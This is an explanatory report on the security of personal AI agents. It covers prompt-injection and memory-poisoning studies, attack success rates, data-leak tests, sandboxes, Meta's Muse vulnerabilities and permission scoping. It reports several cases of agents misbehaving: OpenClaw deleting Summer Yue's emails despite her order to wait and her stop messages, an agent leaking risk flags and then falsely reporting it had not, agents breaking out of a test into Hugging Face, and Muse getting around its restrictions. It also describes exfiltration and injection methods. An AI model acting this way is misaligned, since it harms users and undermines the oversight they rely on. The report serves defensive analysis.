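In one case, the researchers planted a false record that the owner regularly issued refunds in batches. A clean agent asked for confirmation before refunding a batch of customers, but the poisoned agent processed the refunds as routine. In another, they added their own web address to the owner's profile as her backup location, and the agent later uploaded her credentials there. The model could still recognize that credentials were sensitive, but it treated the destination as one the owner had approved.

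The figures for poisoned skills combine two kinds of attack with very different success rates. Claude Opus 4.6 acted on malicious text in a skill's description in 3.3% of runs, while attacks through a skill's script succeeded in 100%. The computer runs the script whether or not the model has read it, so a model's ability to spot manipulation protects the user only if the model inspects the code first. GPT-5.4 sometimes inspected the code, and script attacks succeeded against it in 77.1% of runs.

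These figures measure how much damage a poisoned agent does, not how often an outsider could poison one by email, because the researchers planted the false memories through prompts and installed the malicious skills themselves. The study also used Stripe's test mode and only accounts that the researchers controlled, and the models are now several releases old. A separate worry is that the clean agent carried out about a quarter of the harmful requests without asking, even though nobody had tampered with its files.

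Telling the agent to wait for its owner's approval before changing its memory or identity files reduced the share of malicious changes that got through from 87.0% to 5.0% on average. It also reduced the share of legitimate updates that succeeded, such as noting a contact's details, from 100% to 13.2% or less, depending on the model. Owners could presumably keep more of these updates by approving each one. A safety checklist that the agent consulted before acting did better in some respects. On Sonnet 4.5, it reduced the success rate of memory attacks from 89.2% to 17.5%, although poisoned skills still succeeded 63.8% of the time.

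### Current attack success rates

Developers now publish some prompt injection test results in system cards, the documents that describe how they tested a new model. The most comparable figures come from a Gray Swan benchmark that measures how often at least one of up to 15 attempts succeeds. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) quotes the results from Anthropic's July card for Claude Opus 5, which also covers rival models. iAfrica describes a public tracker that Gray Swan launched in late 2026. The table combines these figures with two results from other tests.

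| Model | Test | Attack success rate | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | Up to 15 attempts | 2.0% | Schneier on Security |
| Gemini 4 Argon | Up to 15 attempts | 2.3% | iAfrica |
| Muse Spark | Up to 15 attempts | 16.5% | Schneier on Security |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Up to 15 attempts | 20.0% | Schneier on Security |
| Nemotron 3.5 Super VL | Up to 15 attempts | 94.3% | iAfrica |
| GPT-6 Sol | OpenAI's figure for injection through outside content | About 2.9% | Cross |
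| Claude Opus 5 as a browser agent | 129 scenarios | 0% | The Decoder |

The GPT-6 Sol figure is 100% minus the 97.13% robustness score that OpenAI reported in October. The tests differ, so the figure doesn't show that GPT-6 Sol is about as safe as Opus 5. GPT-6 Sol scored 99.99% against attacks typed directly into the conversation, but a personal agent that reads email mostly faces attacks through outside content, so the 97.13% score is the relevant one.

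Open-weight models such as Nvidia's Nemotron, which anyone can download and run, generally did worse on the tracker. The two smaller versions of GPT-5.6 also did worse than Sol, at 30.4% and 43.9%. OpenClaw lets users choose the model, so someone who picks a cheap one, or a local one to keep her data off a company's servers, may make her agent much easier to hijack.

The safeguards around a model also affect how often attacks succeed. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports the 0% result for Anthropic's own software. VentureBeat reports that attacks on the browser agent with the earlier Opus 4.8 succeeded 31.5% of the time without Anthropic's additional safeguards and 0.5% of the time with them. Someone who connects the same model to OpenClaw may not get those safeguards, so the lower figure may not apply.

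Results also depend heavily on which attacks the testers try. OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026), published in July, says the company's latest models had already saturated the commonly used robustness tests, scoring too close to the maximum for the tests to be informative. In the same month, Anthropic's card put GPT-5.6 Sol at 20.0% within 15 attempts. Anthropic has an obvious interest in that comparison, but OpenAI's own results for GPT-5.6 suggest something similar. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports low failure rates for direct attacks and higher ones for attacks through tools and outside content.

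An agent that resists every attack in a test may still be vulnerable to new ones. Heaton (2026), in *The safety number that was zero until someone tried*, describes a commissioned test in which no attack succeeded against an automatic mode of Anthropic's coding agent, and an independent researcher who later succeeded in roughly 60 to 80% of a small number of attempts. A fixed set of attacks can't show how a system will hold up against someone who studies it and designs a new attack. According to Schneier on Security's post, preventing prompt injection is impossible in the general case, although developers are getting much better at blocking specific kinds.

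### How small rates add up

A low success rate can still mean a large risk for an agent that reads hostile material again and again. Suppose each hostile item has a 1% chance of hijacking the agent, and the items are independent of each other. The agent then has a 99% chance of resisting any one item and a chance of 0.99^100, or about 37%, of resisting 100 in a row. The chance that at least one succeeds is

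1 − 0.99^100 ≈ 63%.

With ten hostile items, the risk is about 10%. If a better model reduces the rate for each item to 0.1%, the risk reaches 63% at about 1,000 items.

The available data don't support the strong assumption that attempts are independent. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives rates for the same model at different numbers of attempts, which can be compared with what independence would predict from the single-attempt rate.

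| Attempts | Predicted if independent | Measured for Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.7% | 4.7% |
| 10 | 38% | 33.6% |
| 100 | 99% | 63% |

The prediction is fairly good for ten attempts but much too high for 100. Attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol show the same pattern, with a success rate of 3.1% on one attempt and 20.0% within 15, compared with about 38% if the attempts were independent. This is probably because some situations are much easier to attack than others. An attacker succeeds quickly in the easy situations, while in the hard ones later attempts mostly fail for the same reason as earlier attempts. The risk therefore keeps growing with more attempts, but more slowly than the formula implies.

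An attacker who learns from failures could make the risk grow faster. Someone who finds an email that works against a popular agent can also send it to everyone who might be running that agent, and hijack many of the agents on the same day. An average rate per item is a poor guide to the chance of so many hijackings at once.

The number of hostile items is even less certain. An agent may read thousands of emails in a year, but the only ones that count are those that contain an injection and get past the spam filter. For most people, that number may currently be close to zero. It could rise quickly if personal agents become common enough for criminals to add injections to ordinary spam, and it's probably already higher for executives, journalists and others whose data is worth a targeted attack. The published success rates don't measure this number, so they can't be converted into a yearly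 risk for a typical user.

### Leaks without an attacker

An agent can also expose personal data when nobody is trying to manipulate it. The AI safety institutes of Singapore and Korea tested this together in June 2026. *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents*, by Baek, Noh and colleagues, describes 12 routine tasks in which the agent had to use sensitive information without sharing too much of it. In one, the agent scheduled a follow-up meeting with another company and sent everyone a summary of the last meeting, whose notes included an internal remark about possibly suing that company. In another, it booked a flight with the user's passport and card numbers and added the trip to a calendar that other people could see.

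Each institute designed six of the 12 tasks and built its own version of the test environment. Both institutes ran three unnamed models ten times on every task, for a total of 720 runs. A fourth model played the user and judged each run against 5 to 15 yes-or-no criteria. Some criteria were about correctness, such as whether the agent had invited the right people, and others were about safety, such as whether an email to outsiders included the internal remark.

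Depending on the model, the environment and the set of tasks, the agents were fully correct and fully safe in 15.0% to 58.3% of the runs. Adding up the scored runs from both institutes gives these totals for each model:

| Model | Met every correctness criterion | Met every safety criterion | Met both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A (closed) | 55% | 49% | 18% |
| Model B (closed) | 58% | 79% | 40% |
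| Model C (open-weight) | 52% | 45% | 22% |

The agents often completed a task correctly but mishandled data while doing it. The clearest case was a customer-service task in which a pushy customer asked about a delayed laptop and demanded to know who the supplier was and what it charged. In every one of Singapore's runs, Models A and C met all the correctness criteria, which would have earned them a perfect score on a test of correctness alone, but failed at least one safety criterion.

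The agents were good at protecting obvious secrets such as passwords. They did worse when the right choice depended on the recipient or the setting. For example, when they turned internal support tickets into public help articles, they left customers' details in. In one refund case, the agent noted that it must not reveal the company's internal risk flags to the customer, and then revealed them in its next message. Afterward it reported that it hadn't, which would have misled a user who relied on its account.

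These results are serious, but failing one criterion out of many was enough to fail a run, and the agents met between 80% and 100% of the individual safety criteria that applied. In some failures, the information stayed inside a company, such as an access token in an email to a support engineer. Most of the tasks came from offices and customer service, where the agent handles other people's data under written rules, so the percentages don't transfer directly to a personal agent. A personal agent still has to decide what each recipient should see, however. When it tells a hotel about a late arrival, for example, it might also pass on the reason for the delay, which could be a medical appointment in the user's calendar.

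The two institutes also got different scores on the same tasks. On Singapore's six tasks, Model B was fully correct and safe in 58.3% of Singapore's runs and 35.0% of Korea's. Judging was probably not a large source of error, since human reviewers agreed with the judge on 99.3% of the criteria they checked in Singapore's sample and 95.6% in Korea's. The difference in scores seems to come from details of the tools and the simulated user, so a real agent's safety may also depend on such details.

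### What happened to Summer Yue's inbox

The best-known accident with a personal agent happened in February 2026 to Summer Yue, the director of alignment at Meta's superintelligence lab. After OpenClaw had managed a small test inbox well for weeks, she connected it to her main inbox. According to TechBriefly (2026), she told it to suggest what it would archive or delete and to do nothing until she said so. It began deleting emails anyway. She messaged it from her phone to stop, but it kept going until she ran to the Mac mini that hosted it.

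Accounts of what the agent deleted differ. TechBriefly reports more than 200 emails, and Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* reports hundreds. Kate Crawford, a researcher at the University of Southern California, said in a talk that the agent deleted the entire inbox. Ahmed (2026) quotes the talk in *The world’s largest tech gathering is talking about ‘accountability laundering’*. Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* instead reports that the agent deleted files from Yue's Mac. Yue's post describes the agent "deleting your inbox", which supports the accounts that mention email. The figure of more than 200 is the most specific, and Axios probably confused the computer the agent ran on with the data it deleted.

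Yue trusted the agent with her real inbox because it had done well on a small one, which she called a "rookie mistake". Slashdot's *Meta AI Security Researcher Said an OpenClaw Agent Ran Amok* reports that she believes the larger inbox triggered compaction, in which the runtime replaces earlier parts of a long conversation with a summary to stay within the model's limit. If the summary left out her instruction to wait, the model would have continued sorting the mail without it. No independent investigation has confirmed her explanation, but it is consistent with the agent's good behavior on the smaller inbox.

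No attacker was involved, so better resistance to prompt injection would not have helped. Yue had told the agent to wait, but that instruction was part of the conversation and could be lost or ignored. The mailbox access she had granted still let the agent delete messages.

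## What a sandbox still protects once accounts are connected

A virtual machine would not have protected Yue's emails, because the agent could still have used its access to her mailbox from inside one. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) describes the general problem that a valid credential may let an agent into a system but doesn't establish what the agent is allowed to do there.

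A VM protects the computer it runs on, including the user's files, stored passwords and logged-in browser. On a company's servers, where many customers' agents share hardware, VMs also keep one customer's agent away from another's data. Neither protection covers an email account once the agent holds a token for it.

An attacker who hijacks such an agent may also get into accounts that the user never connected. Many websites let people reset a forgotten password through an emailed link. In *Agentic Email* (2026), the software developer Martin Fowler warns that an attacker could have the agent forward the reset email and then delete it from the inbox.

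### Containers, virtual machines, spare computers and folders

A container gives a program its own view of the files and the network, but the program still shares the host computer's kernel, the core of its operating system. A virtual machine (VM) has its own kernel, so an attacker who takes over the whole VM still needs a flaw in the virtualization software to reach the host. VMs are generally harder to escape than containers, but they start more slowly and use more memory.

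Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* describes how Claude runs code in the claude.ai chat, using a container on Anthropic's servers whose files last only for the session. A hijacked agent there can reach those files and any services the user has connected, but not the user's computer. This isolation also means the agent has no lasting workspace and can't see the files on the user's disk.

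Claude Cowork, Anthropic's desktop agent for office work, runs its code in a VM on the user's computer. The VM can access one shared folder, which the user can make read-only or open to changes, with or without deletions. The user's credentials stay outside the VM. A hijacked agent could read everything in the folder and perhaps ruin it, but it couldn't reach the rest of the disk. Anthropic notes that this limit holds only until the user adds connectors, which link the agent to services such as email.

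Folder limits also depend on careful programming. A symbolic link is a file that points to another location, so a link inside the shared folder can lead to private files outside it. The software has to find where the link leads, then check whether the agent may open that location.

An agent on a dedicated computer, such as the Mac minis that Yue and Ng used, shares neither a kernel nor a disk with the user's main machine. But if the agent runs directly on that computer, it can reach everything stored there, including its own access tokens, and possibly other devices on the home network. Any malicious software an attacker installs stays until the owner notices and wipes the machine, whereas the claude.ai container disappears after the session.

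| Sandbox | What a hijacked agent can still reach | What it can't reach unless the sandbox fails |
|---|---|---|
| Temporary container on a company's server | The session's files | The user's computer and other customers' data |
| VM with nothing shared | Everything inside the VM | The host's files, passwords and browser sessions |
| VM with one shared folder | The VM and that folder | The rest of the host's disk |
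| Dedicated computer | Everything on that computer, and possibly devices on the same network | Files on the user's main computer |

If the user connects her email, the mailbox belongs in the middle column of every row.

Even without an email account, data can leave through a connection that the sandbox has to permit. Cowork has to contact Anthropic's servers, so they were on its list of permitted addresses. An outside researcher put a file in the shared folder that contained hidden instructions and a key to the researcher's Anthropic account. Claude followed the instructions and uploaded other files from the folder to that account. The network filter let the files through because the address was approved. Anthropic concluded that the sandbox "worked perfectly, and yet the data was exfiltrated". Anthropic now checks that each request to its servers carries the session's own token, which blocks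 this route but not similar ones through other approved services.

A strict sandbox can still stop attacks that the model's safeguards miss. In an internal exercise in February 2026, an Anthropic researcher tricked an employee into giving Claude Code, the company's coding agent, a prompt that looked like routine setup work. The prompt included an instruction to read the employee's cloud credentials and send them to an outside address. Claude did so in 24 of 25 attempts. Because the request came from the user, the model's safeguards had nothing suspicious to detect. Anthropic concluded that only limits on file and network access would have stopped the attack, because those limits don't depend on the model detecting it.

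Isolation can fail. The evaluation organization METR reported in August 2026 that in July, OpenAI agents that were supposed to stay inside a test had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Anthropic says the standard components of its sandboxes have been dependable and the failures were in parts it built itself, such as the network filter in Cowork. Some business customers also disliked that the isolation of Anthropic's VM kept their security software from monitoring the agent.

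### Meta's Rule of Two

If a sandbox can't make a connected account safe, a designer can instead restrict what the agent combines. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025), which builds on the lethal trifecta, says an agent should have at most two of three properties in any one session:

- A: it processes untrustworthy inputs.
- B: it has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- C: it can change something or communicate externally.

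Property C covers more than the outward communication in Willison's version. An agent that deletes emails or refunds customers has it, even if it sends no data out. If a task needs all three properties, Meta says the agent should not work autonomously and should have at least a person's approval or another reliable check.

Any of the three can be removed, but each removal limits the agent differently. Meta's example of an agent without private data (A and C) is a research assistant that can visit any website and fill in forms, using a browser with no saved logins. The only information it has about the user is what they put in the prompt. This arrangement is nearly pointless for an email agent, and Meta suggests it there only for a test environment.

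An agent that reads no untrusted content (B and C) could keep its access to the mailbox and its ability to send email, but it would process only messages from trustworthy senders, such as close friends. The user with the Lisbon trip would have to add the airline and the hotel to a list of trusted senders before the agent could see their emails. The agent also wouldn't be much help with a backlog that is largely mail from strangers. The list reduces the risk without eliminating it, because a trusted sender may forward a hostile message or lose control of an account. Meta's other example, a coding agent inside a company, seems more practical because the company can check who wrote each piece of data the agent reads.

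The remaining option is an agent that reads everything but can't act or communicate freely (A and B). Meta's travel assistant searches the web and has access to the user's private details, but asks her to confirm every booking or payment. It may open web addresses returned by a trusted source but not ones it constructs itself, because an agent can hide private data in an address. Confirming takes only a few clicks for the Lisbon trip, but confirming every move for several thousand emails would take about as long as sorting them by hand.

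An agent can also switch from one pair to another during a session. Meta suggests that it could use the internet first, then lose its ability to communicate before opening private systems. The Lisbon agent could look up the route from the airport to the hotel, disconnect from the web, and then read the user's mail. If it learned from the mail that the hotel had moved her to another branch, it couldn't go back online to check the new route without starting again.

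Starting a new session is less of a safeguard for agents with a memory. The rule applies to one session, and Meta describes a new session as having a fresh context. But if a hostile web page poisons the agent's memory in one session, the poisoned memory can still affect what the agent does with private data in the next. A designer who wants to rely on the rule would have to treat the memory as untrusted too, or keep separate memories for different kinds of session.

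Meta acknowledges that the rule doesn't protect against an agent's own mistakes and that a user may confirm a harmful action without reading it. It also expects the rule to suit some popular uses poorly, especially agents that work in the background, where stopping to ask a person is disruptive or ineffective.

### A read-only email agent

Fowler describes a design like this that someone he spoke to uses. The agent runs in a sandbox with read-only access to the email and no internet connection. It writes draft replies and other proposed actions to a text file for the user to review. The file is plain text because a formatted document could contain instructions that the user can't see.

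A hostile email can still manipulate this agent, but the agent can't send anything to the attacker or delete or move messages. The connections need some care, because the mail has to get into the sandbox and, unless the model also runs there, the text has to go to the model's provider. A separate program that the agent can't control could handle both transfers.

Fowler calls the arrangement "far less capable than full agentic email". For the Lisbon trip, the agent could find both of the airline's emails and draft a message to the hotel with the correct time, but it couldn't look up how long the journey from the airport takes, and the user would have to send the message. The arrangement would be most useful to someone who mainly struggles with writing replies or finding things in old mail.

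Some risk remains when the user reviews the drafts. An injected instruction could make the agent leave an urgent message out of its summary, or put a false bank account number in a reply that otherwise looks right. The false number does harm only if the user copies the draft without noticing it, which is much harder for an attacker to arrange than an automatic send.

### Giving the agent its own accounts

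Ng and Bruno F gave their agents separate email accounts. An agent with its own account can act but sees only what reaches that account, whereas a read-only agent sees the user's whole mailbox but can't act.

If the agent has its own email account, the user can forward it the messages she wants help with. Someone who hijacks the agent gets those messages and anything else in that account, but not her ten-year archive. Any messages the attacker sends come from the agent's address, so her friends and colleagues have some reason to be suspicious. She can also close the agent's account without losing her own.

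The agent can do much less under this arrangement. It won't notice a changed flight unless it receives the airline's email, and the user has to pick out the messages that matter, as she does when she pastes in excerpts. A hotel may refuse to discuss a guest's booking with someone writing from an unfamiliar address. Read-only access to the user's calendar, which Bruno F allowed, helps somewhat because the agent can check for conflicts.

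The protection also weakens with use. Every forwarded email adds private data to the agent's account, and anyone who learns the account's address can write to it, so the problem the account was meant to avoid may return on a smaller scale. Regularly deleting old messages would help.

Anthropic treats it as an open question whether an agent should have its own identity or act as an extension of the user with her permissions, and suggests that the eventual answer may be a blend. Cowork already does something in between by giving its VM a temporary token with fewer powers than the user's own credentials. Anthropic can revoke that token without locking her out.

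### Muse

Muse, the personal agent that Meta launched in the United States on September 8, 2026, has all three properties in the company's Rule of Two: it reads emails and websites, holds private data, and can send messages and make purchases. The Straits Times' *Meta bolsters Muse safety warning after security vulnerability found, The Information reports* gives an outside estimate of 2.8 million downloads in the first two weeks, so Muse's design probably affects many people who would never set up a VM themselves.

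Most of the sandboxes above keep personal data out, but Meta built one to hold it. Sheasha (2026) explains in *How We Built Safety Into Muse* that each user gets a dedicated cloud VM, which stores her files and the credentials for every service she connects. Inside the VM, the agent, its tools and its workspace run in a container called the runtime cell. The security services run in the VM but outside the cell, so an attacker who gained full control of the cell would still have only an ordinary user's rights in the rest of the VM.

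When Muse sends an email, several of these parts come into play:

1. The model outputs a tool call, and the agent prepares the request with a stand-in for the real credential.
2. The request goes to a separate process called the Sentinel, which checks everything the agent tries to send to the internet. If an existing policy covers the request, the Sentinel lets it through. If not, it asks the user.
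3. Another process replaces the stand-in with the real token at the edge of the VM, and the request continues to the mail server.

AI Central's *Zuckerberg’s Persistent Assistant* describes the stand-ins. Payments work similarly, with a card number valid for one purchase. A hijacked Muse therefore can't steal a password or token and give it to an attacker to use elsewhere. This is a real improvement on how OpenClaw stores credentials. But as with NemoClaw, hiding the token doesn't prevent misuse, so the user also depends on the Sentinel's policies and her own answers.

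Meta's *Introducing Muse* says users can choose whether the agent only reads their mail or also sends it. These limits and Muse's requests for approval matter because prompt injection still sometimes works on Muse Spark, the model behind the agent. Sheasha says Meta designed the system assuming that the agent may be under attack.

Some data still leaves the VM, because the model runs on other servers, and Sheasha says Muse sends out some usage data as well.

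#### Meta's own access

A user who trusts the VM also has to trust the company that runs it. Meta's policies forbid employees to look inside the VM, but David Singleton, a vice president of engineering at Meta, told Wired that the company technically could do so, according to SiliconANGLE's *Meta debuts its ‘secure by design’ personal AI agent Muse* (2026).

Meta has announced a Confidential VM to change this. The VM would run in a trusted execution environment, a protected part of the hardware that hides its contents from whoever operates the machine, and only the user would hold the encryption key. AI Central reports that Moxie Marlinspike, founder of the messaging app Signal, is designing it, and that Meta has promised to publish the design and have it independently audited but has given no date for either. At the launch, Meta promised the VM for later in 2026, and it doesn't appear to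 have shipped yet.

If it works, the Confidential VM will protect users from curious employees, and probably from anyone who breaks into Meta's systems or orders the company to hand over data. How much it hides from Meta will also depend on the servers that run the model, since they have to process the user's text. It won't prevent prompt injection, because the agent must read the data to work with it, and a hijacked agent can misuse that data even if nobody outside the VM can see it.

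#### What outsiders and Meta's staff found

Nobody seems to have published a systematic independent test of Muse. The evidence comes from leaked documents, individual researchers and Meta's bug bounty, which pays outsiders to report flaws. eWEEK's *Meta Muse $300,000 Bug Bounty Security Flaw Explained* reports that by November 2, Meta had paid about $1.2 million for 64 valid findings out of more than 630 submissions.

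The reports most relevant to the sandbox are about escapes from the VM. Koebler (2026), in *Meta Rushed to Fix Muse ‘VM Escape' Vulnerability Immediately Before Launch*, cites an internal post in which Meta executives describe "a sudden spike in reported KVM escapes". KVM is the virtualization software built into Linux, and Muse runs on it. Meta began fixing the problems on August 27, less than two weeks before the launch, partly by limiting which network addresses the agents could reach. An anonymous Meta employee said at least one flaw could have let an ordinary Muse user access sensitive internal databases. The employee also said many senior engineers considered a massive data breach inevitable, but this is one person's account of other people's opinions, and Koebler notes that a security push before a big launch isn't unusual. Still, the executives' post independently supports the claim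 that the VMs had serious flaws. Several of these flaws were in the standard Linux software, which suggests some caution about Anthropic's view that standard components are the dependable ones.

Attackers could also get at personal data without breaking out of a VM. About four months before the launch, a researcher found that a login check trusted any request with a certain label, which Meta's own systems were supposed to add. After a change to those systems, outsiders' requests could carry the label too. The researcher could read conversations and access tokens on test VMs that Meta employees used. Meta paid $300,000 for the report, the program's largest award.

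Another researcher's web page imitated the messages of Muse's browsing tool and got the agent to do things that its safeguards should have blocked. A third finding, which bears on Fowler's worry about password resets, was that specially formatted text got past the filter that removes one-time passcodes from emails before the agent can read them. Meta says it has fixed both problems, and that its classifiers now detect the web page attack and 100 variations of it. eWEEK notes that no outsider has validated this and that Meta gave no false alarm rate.

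In September, a researcher reported an attack that could have exposed the emails and files in a user's VM. Asianet Newsable's *META Stock Drops 3.4%* explains that the attacker would have had to get the user to ask Muse about a malicious link, and the user would then have had to select "allow" on a security warning. Meta responded by making the warning clearer. Later that month, the security researcher Patrick Wardle found that other applications on a user's own computer could take control of the user's Muse, according to Multiplayer.it's *Corsa contro il tempo per un bug da 300.000 dollari*.

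| Reported flaw | Where the weakness was | What was at risk |
|---|---|---|
| VM escapes before the launch | Virtualization software | Meta's internal databases, in at least one case |
| Trusted label on requests | Login check in front of the VM | Conversations and tokens on test machines |
| Imitated browsing messages | The model's reading of a web page | Actions that the safeguards should have blocked |
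| Specially formatted passcodes | Email filter | One-time passcodes |
| Malicious link | Handling of a web page, with the user's approval | Emails and files in the user's VM |
| Control by other applications | Software on the user's computer | Control of the user's Muse |

Only the first of these is a failure of the VM's isolation. The table covers a small part of the 64 findings, so the proportions mean little, but it gives an idea of how many other ways someone could reach the data once it is inside. However, these reports came from people looking for flaws, and none describes a criminal using one against a real customer. Paying for such reports also lets Meta fix problems that might otherwise stay hidden.

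Some alarming stories about Muse are weaker evidence than they look. In *I asked Meta’s Muse for its filesystem*, James (2026) describes asking the agent to archive every file it could see and send the archive to his Google Drive. He got 6.8 GB, including memory files, logs and cryptographic key files. But he was exporting his own session to his own account, and he did not demonstrate the container escape claimed in a message from Muse. The case does show how much data can leave at once if the system accepts that the user asked for it. Tom's Hardware's *Meta Muse runs agents on AMD EPYC Turin hosts* relays a blogger's claim that Muse offered to set up remote command-line access to its VM. An attacker might be able to exploit this, though apparently nobody has.

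Mistakes by the agent may be the more common problem. AI Central cites a Reuters report on employees who tested Muse around the time of the launch. One was happy with how it handled the travel arrangements on a three-week honeymoon. For others, the agent got around its restrictions and exposed personal iCloud photos, or monitoring tasks stopped running without explanation.

### Gemini Spark

Someone who keeps her email in Gmail and connects it to Muse gives a second company access to it. If she uses Google's Gemini Spark instead, the email stays with the company that already stores it, but a hijacked Spark could still misuse the mailbox.

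Google also monitors Spark live so it can respond to problems such as accidental deletion of data (Google DeepMind, 2026). The company says most events its monitoring flags involve no hostile intent, and often result from an agent misreading a request or pursuing the user's goal too eagerly. A VM does little about such errors inside a connected account. A monitor might stop them, though Google gives no figures for how often it succeeds.

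### Working with fewer interruptions

A sandbox can also make an agent more useful. If nothing in a sandbox is valuable or hard to restore, the user has little reason to approve each step, and the agent can work for hours on its own. Microsoft similarly argues that a company should put its controls outside the agent's reach and leave the agent fully capable within them, because more approval requests don't necessarily make a system safer.

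Anthropic's Claude Code could at first read files freely but had to ask before it changed a file, ran a command or used the network. Anthropic found that users approved about 93% of these requests and paid less attention as the requests piled up. The company then added a sandbox that lets the agent change files within the project's folder but blocks the network by default. Within those limits, the agent can mostly work without asking, and Anthropic reports that permission requests fell by 84%.

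This is good evidence that a sandbox can replace a large share of approvals, at least for programming. However, it comes from the company that makes the product and doesn't measure how much more work people got done. Programming suits sandboxing because most of the work happens in one folder and the user can inspect the result before publishing it.

The reduction in approval requests would probably be much smaller for an email agent. The agent could draft and sort freely in a copy of the mailbox, but sending a reply or deleting the original affects the real account, and those are the steps a user most wants to check. The reduction could be larger for a personal agent during the parts of a task that don't touch an account. While the agent compares hotels or fills in an expense spreadsheet in its VM, it doesn't need to ask about every file, so the user can concentrate on checking the payment.

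## Limiting access to the task and asking the user

A sandbox does little to protect an email account once the agent holds a token for it, but a user can choose how much the token allows. Someone who wants help with one trip doesn't have to give the agent indefinite permission to read and delete all her email and send messages from her account. It is hard to work out what access the task needs, and to decide what should happen if the agent needs more.

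### Ways to narrow access

When a user connects an account, the provider usually issues a token with a list of scopes, which are named permissions such as reading mail or sending it. The provider's server refuses any request outside the list, whatever the model outputs, so a scope is more dependable than an instruction in the conversation. A user or designer can also limit access by account, record, time or task. Each limit has a drawback, as the Lisbon trip shows.

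| Limit | Example | What the agent can no longer do |
|---|---|---|
| Account | Email and calendar, but not the bank | Check whether the balance covers the hotel |
| Action | Reading mail, but not sending it | Tell the hotel about the late arrival |
| Record | Only emails from the airline and the hotel | Find the strike warning that a colleague forwarded |
| Time | Access ends when the user lands at home | Claim compensation for a delayed return flight |
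| Task | Only what it takes to tell the hotel the arrival time | Deal with anything else that comes up |

Not every provider offers all of these. Google, for example, has separate scopes for reading and sending Gmail messages, but the reading scope covers the whole mailbox. A user who wants to share only her travel emails has to filter them with another program or forward them to the agent's own account.

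*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) argues that a system should authorize each action when the agent attempts it, rather than rely on broad credentials granted at the start, because valid credentials don't show that the user wanted the agent to send a particular email.

Narrow permissions are hard to set in advance for a general-purpose agent because it often discovers what it needs partway through a task. Suppose the user asks only for a message to the hotel about her arrival time. The agent reads her mail and finds that the flight now lands late in the evening. According to the hotel's website, reception closes at ten, and guests who arrive later must fill in a form and guarantee the room with a card. The agent now needs to submit a web form and use her card, neither of which she mentioned. If she had to fix the permissions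 at the start, she would have had to either grant access to her card for a task that might not need it or accept that the agent would stop halfway.

### AgentSandbox

In May 2025, a design named AgentSandbox took a different approach to this problem, by separating the agent that knows the user from the agent that does the work. Zhang, Su and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Agents Should Employ Security Principles*, illustrate it with a user who wants a five-day trip to Paris:

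1. The user sends her request to a persistent agent. It holds her long-term profile, such as card numbers, contact details and travel preferences, but has no direct contact with outside services.
2. A component named the data minimizer selects the parts of the profile that the task needs. Her travel preferences are relevant, but her social security number isn't.
3. A new, short-lived agent receives the selection and searches for flights and hotels. It starts without any personal data and can get more only through the minimizer. If the minimizer withholds something, the agent may ask the user to justify releasing it.
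4. A firewall checks everything that passes between this agent and outside services. It converts incoming replies into a fixed format and checks outgoing messages for data that the agent has no authority to share.
5. A filter checks the results before the persistent agent receives them, and the system discards the short-lived agent.

If a compromised flight search tool returns a note telling the agent to pay an attacker $500, the firewall should reject it, because the format of a flight result doesn't allow for such an instruction. A hotel service can't trick the agent into revealing the user's social security number, because the agent doesn't have it. An attacker who hijacks the short-lived agent loses control of it when the task ends, which also makes it harder to poison the user's long-term profile.

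Users can't write a sharing policy for every task, so the system writes its own. It tries a policy, scores the result on task success and privacy, and revises the prompts that express the policy.

Zhang and colleagues tested the design with GPT-4o on AgentDojo, a benchmark of 97 tasks in banking, travel, workplace chat and office work. The table shows their results averaged over the four groups of tasks.

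| Defense | Completed without an attack | Completed under attack | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83.8% | 58.8% | 44.4% |
| Choosing the tools before starting | 71.2% | 60.1% | 8.9% |
| Stopping when a detector finds an injection | 36.6% | 18.5% | 6.8% |
| Repeating the user's request after every tool call | 85.7% | 68.3% | 27.3% |
| AgentSandbox | 82.0% | 65.0% | 4.3% |

(The paper's text gives 58.84% as the attack success rate without a defense, but that is the average for tasks completed under attack.)

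Choosing the tools before starting is a simple form of least privilege. A model predicts from the request which tools the task will need, and the agent loses access to the rest. This prevented most attacks but reduced task completion by 12.6 percentage points, which fits the concern that an agent's needs are hard to predict. AgentSandbox reduced completion by only 1.8 points, too small a difference to mean much with 97 tasks. Its loss was larger on office work, the group closest to a personal agent's job, where completion fell from 77.5% to 70.0%.

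Zhang and colleagues call the evaluation preliminary. It used an older model, and the main comparison used one style of attack, a message telling the agent to do something else first. The persistent agent still holds the whole profile, so a flaw in that agent would expose all of it.

The minimizer can make mistakes that nobody notices. If it leaves out a shellfish allergy when the user asks for a restaurant, the short-lived agent may book an unsuitable one with no sign that anything is missing. But the iPrefBench results suggest that passing on only a small selection may do little harm when the selection is good.

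### Predicting permissions from the request

A system could also read each request and grant only the permissions it seems to need. *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (Noyan, 2026) tested this with 600 invented requests to agents at a fictional company with six departments. Each request has a label listing the minimum permissions it needs, out of 15 possible permissions such as reading a database or emailing someone outside the company.

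Noyan trained a small language model (355 million parameters) on 500 of the requests and tested it on the other 100. For comparison, Noyan gave Claude Haiku 4.5, a much larger general-purpose model, the list of permissions and six worked examples.

| | Small trained model | Claude Haiku 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks denied a permission they needed | 21% | 11% |
| Tasks granted a permission they didn't need | 23% | 42% |

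Both models give a confidence for each permission, and the system grants permissions whose confidence exceeds a threshold. A stricter threshold prevents some unnecessary grants but denies more necessary permissions. With the strictest threshold, the small model denied something necessary in 27% of tasks. With the loosest, it did so in 16% but granted something unnecessary in 41%. Before the experiments, Noyan had decided that a system fit for real use should deny a necessary permission in fewer than 10% of tasks, and that at least 90% of the permissions it grants should be necessary. Neither model met both conditions at any setting.

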